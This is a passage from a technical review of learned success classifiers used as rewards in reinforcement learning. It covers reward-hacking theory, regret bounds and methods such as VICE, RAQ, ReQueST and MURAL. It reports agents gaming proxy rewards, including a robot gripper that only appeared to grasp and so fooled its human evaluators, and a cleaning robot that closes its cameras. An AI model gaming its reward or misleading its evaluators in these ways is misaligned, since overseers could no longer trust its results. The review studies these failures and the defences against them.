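When the search is as weak as ten attempts, the errors make almost no difference, because the agent rarely finds anything that either classifier would accept. After 10,000 attempts, the agent has almost certainly produced a real success, but it usually submits something else. Iyengar reports a similar gap in real answers from a small language model to mathematics problems. The model's attempts eventually included a correct answer for 98 per cent of the problems, but its most common answer was correct for only about 43 per cent.

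A trained policy tends to repeat an accepted outcome that it found early or can reach easily, rather than choosing among accepted outcomes at random. If real successes and false positives were equally easy to reach, about one training run in 21 would settle on a real success, and the other 20 would fail every time by repeating a false positive. But false positives are probably easier to reach on average, because they don't require doing the task, so the agent may never succeed.

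Iyengar shows that when an agent looks for the highest score, its success rate approaches the classifier's precision at the very top of the score range. If the five real successes have the five highest scores, the agent eventually succeeds every time, but if a single failure outscores them, it eventually fails every time. The classifier's accuracy could be 99 per cent in both cases.

Accuracy is a poor guide here because successes are so rare. A classifier that rejected every outcome would be 99.95 per cent accurate but useless as a reward. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) instead describes a verifier by two rates, the share of correct solutions it accepts and the share of incorrect ones it rejects. In the example, these are 100 and 99 per cent. On a test set with equal numbers of successes and failures, the same rates would give a precision of 99 per cent, so the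 test would not reveal that precision is only 4.8 per cent among the 10,000 outcomes. To raise that to 50 per cent, the classifier would have to accept only five failures instead of 100.

*How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) measures these errors directly. It takes simulated robot episodes already flagged as successes and tries to detect which ones really failed. Its main measure is the share of those failures that a detector catches, because overall accuracy is misleading when one class dominates.

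*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* suggests a way to separate errors that exist before training from errors that training amplifies. It subtracts the gap between the learned and the true reward before training from the gap after training. In the example, a random outcome passes the classifier 1.05 per cent of the time and succeeds 0.05 per cent of the time, a gap of one percentage point. After training, the agent's outcomes always pass the same classifier, but if it picks at random among passing outcomes, they succeed at most 4.8 per cent of the time, a gap of about 95 points.

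### Where false positives come from

Some false positives are states unlike any training example. These are the easiest to understand and, in principle, to fix, because a person who sees such a state can label it correctly. But the designer doesn't know in advance which states the agent will reach.

Other mistakes come from features that merely accompany success in the training data. If every picture of a shelved book included a lamp, a classifier could learn to recognise the lamp instead of the book. A test set drawn from the same pictures would not reveal the mistake, because the lamp predicts success there too. But the agent could then earn reward by moving the lamp into view without touching the book.

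*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes reward models that did well on test data, predicting preferences about as accurately as on training data, but produced policies that did very badly by the true reward. Policies trained on the true reward did well, so the learning algorithm wasn't at fault. In one task, the learned reward model gave a simulated arm high reward for folding up and spinning around. The training data contained far more low-reward states on one side of the target than on the other, which may have led the model to reward a direction instead of reaching the target.

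Misleading features can be hard to spot even in a controlled simulation. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) tested a standard adversarial imitation method on four robot-arm tasks with no deliberately misleading features. The method failed on them because, according to the paper, its classifier had learned to recognise the expert by incidental details, such as the positions of distracting objects. A version that constrained the classifier to ignore these details reached expert performance on all four tasks.

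A third kind of false positive is behaviour that looks right on camera or to the person giving the labels. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the work by Christiano and colleagues, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues later cited this as a case of tricking the reward model, but the post says the robot tricked the human evaluators. If so, the reward model may have predicted their judgements perfectly.

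More labels of the same kind would not have helped with the gripper, because people would have kept approving it. OpenAI instead added thick white lines to the scene so the evaluators could judge depth. A sensor can be misled in a similar way without any human error. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats a well-known example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess, so it closes its cameras.

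### When two rewards disagree about policies

Theoretical work calls the learned reward a *proxy* for the true one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when improving a policy by the proxy could make it worse in truth. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under one reward function, and J₂(π) its expected return under the other. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ for which

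J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A tie under either reward doesn't count.

A classifier can be hackable even if it scores every success above every failure. Suppose each attempt in the building earns one reward, based on where it ends. The true reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The learned reward is the classifier's score, which is 0.99 at the goal, 0.6 at the doorway and 0.01 on the ledge. One policy always stops at the doorway, while a second ends at the goal half the time and otherwise on the ledge. The second policy has the higher true return, 0.5 against 0, but the lower learned return, 0.50 against 0.60.

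Skalse and colleagues prove that almost every pair of rewards has this problem. If the agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, a pair is unhackable only when both rewards rank all policies the same way, or when one reward gives every policy the same return. The problem remains even if we consider only policies that score nearly as well as possible.

The idea of the proof is simple when the agent can commit to a plan at the start of an episode. Suppose one policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both, and the agent follows the best one with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. Under each reward, any other policy is as good as this mixture at some value of λ. If the two values differ, a mixture with λ halfway between them is better than the policy under one reward and worse under the other. For the policy that stops at the doorway, the values are 0 under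 the true reward and 0.60 under the learned one, so a mixture with λ = 0.3 is better than that policy under the true reward but worse under the learned one.

With a finite set of policies, two rewards can be an unhackable pair without being equivalent. If the agent can only walk to the goal, the doorway or the ledge, the classifier's score is unhackable because it ranks the goal first and the other two are equally bad under the true reward. The score still isn't equivalent to the true reward, because it rates the doorway and the ledge differently.

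Whether a hackable reward does any damage depends on the environment as well as the classifier. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict, and stress that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". Under the scores above, an agent that can walk reliably to the goal will do so, because the goal has the highest score, 0.99. But if half of all attempts to step from the doorway to the goal end on the ledge, continuing has an expected score of 0.50 and stopping scores 0.60, so the agent stops at the doorway and never succeeds.

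### Small errors and large regret

Hackability is a yes-or-no property, so it doesn't show how much a small error can cost. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, derive a limit on the cost. They study language models, but their mathematics applies to any finite set of outcomes. Let h be the true reward, r the learned reward and ρ the distribution of the examples on which the designer measures the error. *Regret* is how far the trained policy falls short of the one that the same training would have produced from the true reward, after a penalty for moving away from the original policy. They prove that

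regret ≤ (β/2) × C × Var(h − r)

Here β is the strength of the optimisation, and Var(h − r) is the variance of the error over examples from ρ. The *coverage factor* C is the largest ratio between how often a trained policy produces an outcome and how often ρ does. These policies include the ones trained on r, on h and on every weighted average of the two. If training makes an outcome 10,000 times more common than in the test data, C is at least 10,000. A small error guarantees a small regret only if C and β aren't too large.

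The proof assumes that ρ includes everything the original policy can produce. It also assumes that training multiplies the probability of each outcome by e^(β × reward), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. This is the ideal result of a common way of training language models, which real training only approximates.

An upper limit on regret doesn't prove that high regret occurs, so Dandapanthula and colleagues also construct a case where it does. A model gives a good output with probability 1 − ε and one of K bad outputs with probability ε. The true reward is 0 for the good output and −1 for a bad one, but the learned reward gives bad outputs a positive score γ. On samples from the original model, the mean squared error is ε(1 + γ)². After training, the share of bad outputs is

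εe^(βγ) / (1 − ε + εe^(βγ))

With ε = 0.001 and γ = 1, the mean squared error is only 0.004. The share of bad outputs after training is 13 per cent at β = 5, 52 per cent at β = 7 and 96 per cent at β = 10, so the designer cannot predict that share from the error alone, however precisely it is measured.

Labelling more samples from the original model fixes the problem slowly, because very few of them are bad. With K = 100 and β = 10, the paper's formulas imply that about 71,000 labels would still leave at least 72 per cent of the outputs bad, with 95 per cent confidence. If the designer instead samples from a distribution that covers the outputs that training might make common, about 1,500 labels are enough to correct every bad output with the same confidence. These figures assume that each label corrects only the exact output judged. A real classifier would also learn about similar outputs,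 so it would probably need fewer labels in both cases, but it would still learn little about bad outputs from samples that contain almost none.

### What staying near the data changes

One way to limit the damage is to penalise the policy for moving away from a *base policy*, usually the one that produced the training data. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) prove a guarantee for this approach, assuming that the learned and true rewards have a positive correlation r over the states and actions the base policy visits. By their definition, hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the learned reward has a lower true return than the base policy.

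Suppose the base policy produces all 10,000 outcomes equally often. By this definition, an agent that picks randomly among the 105 accepted outcomes isn't hacking, because training has raised its success rate from 0.05 to 4.8 per cent. An agent that repeats one false positive is hacking, because its success rate has fallen to zero.

The guarantee measures improvement over the base policy in standard deviations of each reward:

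true improvement ≥ (1/r) × [learned improvement − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The χ² divergence measures how much the trained policy's visits differ from the base policy's. It is the trained policy's frequency for each state and action divided by the base policy's, minus 1, averaged over the trained policy's visits. It becomes large when the trained policy concentrates on states and actions that the base policy rarely visited.

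In the example, the classifier is 99 per cent accurate, but the correlation is only 0.22. For the agent that spreads its choices over all 105 accepted outcomes, χ² is about 94, and the formula guarantees a success rate of at least 2.4 per cent. The actual rate is 4.8 per cent. For an agent that always produces the same accepted outcome, χ² is 9,999 and the formula guarantees nothing. A penalty on χ² therefore discourages the agent from settling on a single false positive. But it treats all 105 accepted outcomes alike, including the false positives, so it can't raise the success rate above 4.8 per cent.

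The guarantee also doesn't cover a policy that does something the base policy never did, even if that is the only way to succeed. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where the formula never guarantees an improvement, even though a better policy exists within the base policy's range.

The penalty can compare the two policies' actions or the states they visit. Language models are commonly trained with a penalty on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the policies' choices of action, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. Over a long task, small changes in action can add up to very different states. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy brought the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty of this general kind on actions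 alone can guarantee an improvement in every environment. For a chatbot that gives one response to each prompt, the two comparisons are equivalent, so the distinction matters more for robots.

They tested the penalties with hand-written proxy rewards that are prone to hacking. The table shows the median true reward over five runs for three of their simulations. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

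| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse caused by optimising the proxy alone. Only the penalty on visits clearly improved on the base policy in all three simulations, and in the pandemic simulation it still fell far short of training on the true reward. Each result uses the best penalty strength the researchers tried, which would be harder to find without access to the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* extends this work by training a policy against a set of rewards that correlate well enough with the true one.

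Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can fail completely if the errors in the reward are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extremely large errors aren't rare enough. A policy can then raise its average reward without limit by very occasionally producing a huge error, while the penalty stays close to zero and its true performance is no better than the base policy's. A bounded reward prevents this, which favours p over −log(1 − p) and the log-odds as the reward formula. But the agent in the 10,000-outcome example still fails at least 95 per cent of the time, even though its rewards are bounded. Kwa and colleagues also prove a more hopeful theorem for errors that are light-tailed and independent of true performance, but it doesn't apply here because it assumes that true performance has no upper limit, and a success label can't exceed 1.

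A designer can also stop the optimisation early. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies methods that select among a model's outputs with adjustable strength. Under its assumptions, as selection gets stronger, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. If it rises and then falls, the peak is called the *hacking threshold*. The learned reward keeps rising past that point, so the designer needs a separate check of real success to find it, such as having people judge some of the current policy's attempts.

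## Do fresh negatives, human queries and uncertainty estimates prevent exploitation?

A frozen classifier never learns about the states an agent reaches during training, so the natural fix is to keep training the classifier. Researchers have tried labelling the agent's new states automatically, asking a person about a few of them, and scoring unfamiliar states differently from familiar ones. Each approach did better than a frozen classifier in at least some tests, but none guarantees that an agent won't find a false positive, and the automatic labels introduce their own errors.

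### VICE: labelling the agent's own states as failures

VICE, short for variational inverse control with events, is the method that Fu and colleagues built to learn event probabilities from success examples alone. It repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states and actions.
2. Train a classifier, called the *discriminator*, to tell the success examples from the recorded data.
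3. Improve the policy with a reward computed from the discriminator, then go back to step 1.

Suppose the robot finds that a book lying flat on top of the shelf gets a high score. Step 1 then fills the training data with pictures of that book, and step 2 labels them all as failures. The score falls and the robot has to try something else, even if no one notices the mistake. But the loop can only correct a false positive after the robot has visited it, so the robot may visit many false positives before it reaches a real success.

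The discriminator has a fixed form:

D(s, a) = p(s, a) / (p(s, a) + π(a|s))

Here p(s, a) is a neural network's estimate of how likely success is, up to a scaling constant, and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. The odds D/(1 − D) equal p/π, so the log-odds reward is log p(s, a) − log π(a|s). If p is 0.6 and π is 0.2, D is 0.75 and the reward is 1.10. Subtracting log π gives the agent more reward for actions it rarely takes, which discourages it from settling on one behaviour too early.

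Fu and colleagues compared VICE with two alternatives on three simulated tasks. One was an offline classifier, trained once to tell success states from states that a random policy had visited. The other was the true binary reward, which is 1 inside a region around the goal and 0 elsewhere. The table shows the average final distance from the goal over five runs with the ALL query.

| Task | Success examples | Offline classifier | VICE | True binary reward |
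|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, from images | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Ant (four-legged walker) | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pusher (arm pushing a cylinder), from images | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The ant started 3 metres from its goal, so it barely made progress with the offline classifier. With the ANY query it ended 3.93 metres away, further than it began. An ant following a random policy doesn't crawl far, so the classifier probably had few failure examples from places a trained ant can reach.

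VICE beat the true reward on two tasks because its scores rise as the agent approaches the goal. The true reward is always correct, but it is zero until the agent reaches the goal region, and some of the ants seldom or never got there. (The five runs with the true reward had a standard deviation of 1.35, against 0.32 for VICE.) On the pushing task, VICE did about as well as a hand-written reward that used the true positions of the arm and the cylinder. The true reward did better in the maze, where the goal was easier to find.

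### What happens once the agent succeeds

VICE labels everything the agent does as a failure, including its successes. This hardly matters early in training, because there are no successes to mislabel, but later it lowers the score of the behaviour the designer wants.

The formula P(s)/(P(s) + Q(s)) from Goodfellow and colleagues shows how far the goal's score falls, for a discriminator that receives only states as input and trains on balanced classes. Here P is the distribution of the success examples and Q is the distribution of the agent's visits. In the building with five places, suppose that all the success examples show the goal. Before the agent has reached the goal, the goal's score is 1/(1 + 0) = 1. When the agent ends every four-step attempt there, the goal makes up a quarter of the agent's visits and scores 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. If episodes last 20 steps and the agent walks straight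 to the goal and stays, the goal makes up 85 per cent of the visits and scores 0.54.

When the agent's visits match the success examples exactly, P equals Q and the score is one half everywhere. A reward of log D is then −0.69 in every state, which gives the agent no reason to prefer any of them. The fall in the goal's score also rules out a fixed threshold, because under the 0.85 threshold that suits some frozen classifiers, the goal would already earn nothing at a score of 0.8.

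Tasks with several acceptable outcomes have a further problem, because the discriminator in effect rewards the robot for reproducing the mix of outcomes in the success pictures. For example, if half of the pictures show a book in the left slot and half show one in the right, and the robot always uses the left slot, that slot's score falls to 0.5/(0.5 + 1) = 0.33, while the right slot still scores 1. The robot then gets more reward for switching, although both slots are equally good.

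VICE's form is meant to limit this damage. In theory, the network p still gives the right event probabilities when D is one half everywhere, because the formula accounts separately for the policy's own choices. However, Fu and colleagues note that their derivation ignores changes in which states the policy visits, so the negatives are biased. Simpler versions use the discriminator's output directly, so the fading affects them fully. Positive-unlabelled learning corrects for successes hidden among supposed negatives, but VICE doesn't include it.

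### Asking a person about the highest-scoring state

Singh and colleagues took the opposite approach in a method called reinforcement learning with active queries (RAQ), which uses few labels but correct ones. The robot practises with log p as its reward. At fixed intervals the program picks one state from the robot's experience since the last question,

k = argmax over t of log p(success | sₜ)

and shows it to the user, who says whether the task is complete. The program adds the answer to the training data, updates the classifier and lets the robot continue.

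A more usual rule in *active learning*, the study of which examples to label, is to request a label for the state on which the classifier is least certain, with a score near 0.5. Singh and colleagues found that this didn't work very well. It improves the classifier in general, whereas the aim here is to remove false positives. If a doorway scores 0.6 and a bad outcome scores 0.99, the uncertainty rule would select the doorway first and the bad outcome last, even though the bad outcome is the one that the agent will seek. Labelling the highest-scoring states also finds real successes, which are rare and therefore more informative than another failure.

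RAQ learns from only a few dozen of the robot's states, so Singh and colleagues also combined it with VICE. In VICE-RAQ, the discriminator trains on the success examples and on negatives drawn from the whole replay buffer. If the user approves a queried state, the program adds it to the success examples. If the user rejects it, nothing changes, because VICE already treats that state as a failure. The user's answers therefore help only by identifying real successes that VICE would otherwise treat as failures. Copies of an approved state stay in the replay buffer as negatives, but the state appears in training more often as a success, because the buffer holds thousands of other states and the set of successes is small.

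Switching to a replay buffer made VICE practical on a physical robot. The original algorithm learns only from the current policy's attempts and can need millions of steps. It also requires an action with each success example, but a photograph doesn't contain one, so Singh and colleagues sample an action from the current policy.

They tested four methods on a real arm with three tasks: the bookshelf task, the cloth-draping task and pushing a mug onto a coaster. The user supplied 80 pictures of success for each task. The question counts in the table apply only to the two methods in which the user answers questions. Each success rate is an average over ten trials of the trained policy.

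| | Pushing | Draping | Book placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 6,200 steps (90 minutes) | 25,000 steps (4 hours) | 19,000 steps (3 hours) |
| Questions to the user | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Frozen classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RAQ | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| VICE | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| VICE-RAQ | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The pattern suggests that automatic negatives and human answers correct different mistakes. Human answers alone failed on the bookshelf, and automatic negatives alone failed with the mug. But a method that succeeds in ten trials out of ten could still have a true success rate of about 75 per cent, and the mixed results for RAQ and VICE may partly reflect luck in training. Both varied a lot between runs in simulation, where the team ran each method five times per task.

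Those simulations covered pushing a mug, opening a cabinet door and lifting a tennis ball, with 10 success pictures for each task. VICE-RAQ opened the door nearly 100 per cent of the time in all five runs. The frozen classifier failed in almost every run, but so did the true sparse reward, which has no false positives to exploit. Some of VICE-RAQ's advantage must therefore come from its better-graded reward, and the frozen classifier's zero scores on the real robot don't prove that the robot was exploiting it.

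Part of that grading comes from a technique called *mixup*. Neural networks tend to draw a hard boundary between classes, so that the score jumps from near 0 to near 1 and the reward is almost as sparse as a true success signal. Mixup trains the classifier on blends of two examples and their labels:

s̃ = λsᵢ + (1 − λ)sⱼ

ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

The weight λ is a random number between 0 and 1. A blend of 30 per cent success picture and 70 per cent failure picture gets the label 0.3, so the classifier learns scores that change gradually between the two. Mixup helped greatly on the door and ball tasks but made pushing slightly worse. This isn't very surprising, since blending two photographs doesn't show what a half-finished task looks like.

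The user still has to answer dozens of questions for every new task, which Singh and colleagues see as a limitation. The answers also have to be right, because a person fooled by the gripper in front of the camera would label the highest-scoring state a success and reinforce the mistake.

### Asking about behaviour that hasn't happened yet

RAQ and VICE can only correct states that the agent has reached. This is inconvenient when the mistake is dangerous, or when the agent will later work somewhere else. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed generating the questions instead. Their method, ReQueST, first trains a model of the environment on trajectories from random actions. A program then searches for an imaginary trajectory τ that maximises

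J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where p(τ) is the environment model's estimate of how likely the trajectory is, J(τ) measures how useful a question about it would be, and λ sets how realistic it has to be. The user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and the reward model trains on the answers. Only after this process has converged does an agent optimise the reward.

ReQueST uses four versions of J. The first is the predicted reward, which finds candidate false positives as RAQ's rule does. The second is the negative of the predicted reward, which finds behaviour the model predicts is unsafe. The third measures disagreement among four separately trained reward models, and the fourth measures distance from everything labelled so far.

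The clearest experiment was a simple navigation task in a square with a goal region and a trap. During training, the agent started in the lower left corner, far from the trap. At test time, it started in the upper right, with the trap in its way. The reward model was first trained on a few demonstrations in which the good states lay up and to the right of the neutral ones, and it wrongly extrapolated that states even further up and right, past the goal, were also good. ReQueST's first high-reward queries were in the upper right corner. The user labelled them neutral, and after a few more rounds the high-reward queries clustered inside the goal.

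Reddy and colleagues measured the false-positive rate, the share of neutral or unsafe states that the model classified as good. It fell to a low level with ReQueST and stayed higher with two baselines that labelled only real trajectories. One baseline used trajectories from an agent seeking the learned reward, and the other used trajectories from an agent acting at random. ReQueST also learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. The baselines never learned about the trap, and their agents failed in 75 per cent of test episodes.

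The test was built to favour ReQueST, though. The training agent rarely came near the trap, whereas ReQueST could place an imaginary agent anywhere in the square. When the agent started from the same corner in training and in the test, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse. The "user" in all the experiments was a program with access to the true reward, so it could easily answer strange questions that a person might find hard. In a car-racing game played from images, unrealistic questions were less useful, and ReQueST worked best when it asked only about trajectories that were possible according to the environment model.

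In the navigation task, Reddy and colleagues removed one version of J at a time and measured the reward model's accuracy over the whole square. Removing the questions about disagreement reduced accuracy, but removing the high-reward questions didn't. This seems to contradict Singh and colleagues, but they cared about the states that the agent would seek out. Asking about uncertain states is a good way to raise accuracy over the whole square, so the navigation result doesn't show that high-reward questions are useless against exploitation.

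### Giving unfamiliar states the benefit of the doubt

VICE labels every state the agent visits as a negative, which can also stop the agent from exploring. A discriminator trained to fit its data well scores all of these states near zero, including those on the way to success. Stopping training early makes the scores smoother, but they may then lead the agent the wrong way, for example to a spot close to the goal but on the other side of a wall. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) replaces the ordinary classifier with one that scores a state near one half when there is little evidence about it.

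The technique is called *conditional normalised maximum likelihood* (CNML). To score a state s, it trains the classifier twice more:

1. Add s to the data with the label "success", retrain, and record the probability p₁ that the new classifier gives to success at s.
2. Add s with the label "failure" instead, retrain, and record the probability p₀ that this classifier gives to failure at s.
3. Set the reward to p₁/(p₁ + p₀).

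If s looks like hundreds of known failures, adding it once with a success label barely changes the classifier, so p₁ is small, p₀ is close to 1 and the reward is close to 0. If s looks like nothing in the data, the classifier can fit either label, so p₁ and p₀ are both close to 1 and the reward is about one half.

When each state has its own separate score, the result is a simple formula. Let N be the number of times the agent has visited the state and G the number of times it appears among the success examples. After adding one more success, the best estimate of the success probability is p₁ = (G + 1)/(N + G + 1). After adding one more failure instead, the best estimate of the failure probability is p₀ = (N + 1)/(N + G + 1). Therefore

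reward = p₁/(p₁ + p₀) = (G + 1)/(N + G + 2)

We can apply this to the ten logged attempts by treating all forty visits as negatives and giving the agent four pictures of the goal. The last row adds a cellar the agent has never entered.

| Place | Visits (N) | Success pictures (G) | Ordinary classifier | CNML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Hall | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Doorway | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
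| Ledge | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Goal | 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cellar | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0.50 |

The ordinary classifier gives the agent no reason to prefer the doorway to the ledge. CNML does, but only because the agent has visited the doorway less often. CNML also makes the unexplored cellar as attractive as the goal. One visit lowers the cellar's reward to 0.33 and eight visits lower it to 0.10, so the agent soon has little reason to return if it finds nothing there. This kind of bonus, which shrinks with each visit, is a known way to encourage exploration.

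A neural network makes the bonus more selective because evidence about one state also affects the scores of similar states. An unvisited state that resembles the success pictures scores higher than one that resembles known failures. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated arm that has to lift a ball. The rewards rose smoothly towards the target height even though the arm had never lifted the ball that high, while an ordinary classifier produced a sharp boundary.

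Training two new classifiers for every state is far too slow. In these experiments it took 15 to 21 seconds per state, or four to six hours for 1,000 steps of practice. MURAL avoids this with meta-learning, much like the five-picture classifiers of Xie and colleagues. Each small learning problem is a state from the training data paired with one of the two labels. Afterwards, a single correction gives nearly the same result as full retraining. Scoring a state takes about 0.009 seconds, and 1,000 steps of practice take 39 to 74 seconds, compared with 20 to 48 seconds for an ordinary classifier.

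Li and colleagues ran MURAL five times on each of seven simulated tasks: two mazes, three arm tasks, a four-legged walker in a maze and a robot hand that repositions an object. It learned faster than VICE and often ended up performing better. In one comparison of the states each agent visited, VICE's agent got stuck at a point close to the goal in a straight line, while MURAL's found the way round after covering about 70 per cent of the possible states. VICE with a standard novelty bonus did not match MURAL. A version of MURAL that used uncertainty only to reward novelty, without the success examples, also did poorly, so the benefit did not come from exploration alone.

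These results are stronger evidence about exploration than about exploitation. The classifier received the exact positions of everything in most of the tasks, and the position of the object in the hand task. It never received camera images, so the experiments didn't test false positives in which an image merely looks right. Like VICE, MURAL also labels the agent's successes as failures. By the formula above, the goal's reward would fall to 0.05 after 96 visits, although Li and colleagues limit the fall by drawing equal numbers of positive and negative examples for training.

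Rewarding uncertainty makes sense only while the agent keeps practising and the classifier keeps being updated. A high score for the cellar does no lasting harm if the agent goes there, finds nothing and the score drops. If the classifier were frozen, the false positive would remain. Visiting unfamiliar states could also damage a real robot, whereas ReQueST lets a person label those states without sending the robot there.

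### What robot builders do now

The most widely copied robot systems make little use of these methods. In *SERL*, Luo and colleagues let designers choose between a fixed binary classifier and VICE, and recommend VICE to prevent exploitation. But they used fixed classifiers for their own cable and bin tasks, and the robot succeeded in every test trial of both. They used no classifier for inserting a component into a circuit board, because the arm's position was enough to tell whether the part was in place.

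HIL-SERL, the "human in the loop" successor to SERL, has a more detailed procedure. Luo and colleagues choose cameras that show the relevant part of the scene, crop the images and shrink them to 128 by 128 pixels. A person then steers the robot through the task to collect about 200 positive and 1,000 negative images, which requires roughly ten attempts of ten seconds each and takes about five minutes. If the classifier makes mistakes, the person collects extra examples of the false positives or false negatives. The classifier is generally more than 95 per cent accurate on separate test data.

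Successes are the minority here too, so 95 per cent accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. On 1,200 test images with the same mix, it allows 60 errors. If all 60 were false positives, the classifier would accept 6 per cent of the failures. An attempt with 100 images of failure would then have a 99.8 per cent chance of containing at least one false success if the errors were independent. Errors on neighbouring images are not independent, and the real classifiers may have been much more accurate than the stated minimum of 95 per cent. But a reward with that many false positives could not by itself explain HIL-SERL's 100 per cent success on every task in the main comparison. Imitation learning from a similar amount of human data averaged about 50 per cent. On the hardest task, fitting a timing belt with two arms, imitation learning succeeded 2 per cent of the time, while HIL-SERL reached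 100 per cent after six hours of training.

The person supervising training probably accounts for much of the difference. Half of every training batch comes from a buffer of human demonstrations and corrections, so the agent keeps learning from movements that lead to real success. The supervisor would probably also notice if the robot stopped in the wrong place and collected reward there. Adding negatives from that place then does what VICE does automatically, but without labelling real successes as failures. However, Luo and colleagues warn against the supervisor repeatedly taking over for long stretches that end in success, because the agent then overestimates the value of its own earlier states and training can become unstable.

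A later system, *ReF-HIL* (2026), also uses demonstrations and corrections but is designed to learn more from them. It starts each of five real tasks with 20 successful demonstrations and includes HIL-SERL among its baselines. With a person watching, a frozen classifier and a few targeted negatives have been enough for short tasks on a workbench. An agent that practises unattended, or for much longer, has no supervisor to catch the remaining false positives.

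## What is gained by contrasting successful with failed attempts?

An agent that practises for a long time collects many failed attempts, but a goal classifier uses them only to learn what the finished task doesn't look like. A *contrastive reward* compares all the steps of successful attempts with all the steps of failed ones, so it can also score intermediate states, such as a book halfway to the shelf, and guide the agent long before an attempt ends. This is difficult because each attempt has only one label for all its steps.

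### One label for many steps

A success label doesn't show which steps led to the success. *TrajEvolve* (2026) examines a successful attempt in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The agent took four steps to search two irrelevant drawers, then six to find, pick up, clean and deliver the right object. Replaying the attempt with steps left out confirmed that the first four contributed nothing, but the success label covers all ten.

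Failures mislead in the other direction, by making correct steps look bad. According to *InT* (2026), which studies language models that reason through problems, incorrect attempts may contain many correct steps before the first mistake, and a negative mark doesn't show what to change. In the ten logged attempts, the six failures began with the same walk from the start to the hall as the successes, and only the next move was wrong.

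Contrastive rewards use a statistical comparison of successes and failures to estimate which steps mattered. If a step is equally common in both, it probably didn't decide the outcome. This avoids having to replay an attempt with one step missing, which a program can do in a text game but a robot can't easily do after dropping a book, because it would have to return the book to exactly the same grip. *R³L* (2026) applies similar reasoning to pairs of language-model attempts that share an opening and then diverge. Its training excludes the shared opening, because that part can't explain why one attempt did better.

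### Being a success and leading to one

Unlike a goal classifier's score, a contrastive reward depends on whether visits to a state led to success or failure. Four in ten visits to the hall led to the goal, but this share depends on the agent's behaviour as well as the building. It would be 1 if the agent always turned towards the doorway and 0 if it always turned towards the ledge.

Let q be the share of logged visits to a state that ended in success, and p the share of all attempts that succeeded. If no attempt visits the state more than once, Bayes' rule gives

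(share of successes that visit it) / (share of failures that visit it) = q/(1 − q) × (1 − p)/p

For the hall, q and p are both 0.4, so the ratio is 1 and a visit is evidence of neither success nor failure. *Learning from Failures* (Sarangi and Sinha, 2026) derives similar formulas for the choice of action in each state.

Both q and p depend on the agent that gathered the data. Suppose a clumsy robot shelves 30 per cent of its books, mostly by sliding them along the table, and drops three out of four that it lifts. Lifting then has a q of 0.25 and a ratio of 0.78, so a contrastive reward would discourage it, even if a steadier robot would do best by lifting. The comparison therefore needs new attempts as the agent improves.

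### Matching the features of success

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016) describe their method as the first in inverse reinforcement learning to learn from both successes and failures. The designer lists features of each state and action, such as "the robot is next to a person", and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Ordinary methods of this type adjust the weights until the agent's average total for each feature matches the expert's.

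It's less obvious what to do with failures. An attempt may have failed in every respect, or it may have been nearly right and gone wrong on a single feature. Shiarlis and colleagues therefore give each feature two weights, one learned from successes (D) and one from failures (F), and add them together. In each round, a program plans the best policy for the current reward, computes its average feature totals μₖ, and compares them with the totals μₖᴰ and μₖꟳ in the two data sets:

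wₖᴰ ← wₖᴰ − α(μₖ − μₖᴰ)

wₖꟳ = (μₖ − μₖꟳ)/λ

The program computes μₖ separately for each data set, using that set's starting positions. The first rule lowers the weight of anything the agent does more than the expert. The second penalises anything that happens more in the failures than in the agent's behaviour. Suppose the failed attempts spend an average of 2.5 steps next to a person and the agent spends 0.5. The difference is −2, so the failure weight is −0.2 if λ is 10 and −1 if λ is 2. If the failures reach the target as often as the agent does, the failure weight for reaching the target is zero, and its value depends only on the successes. The program starts with a large λ, so the failures have almost no effect at first, and lowers it gradually because sudden changes can make the policy oscillate.

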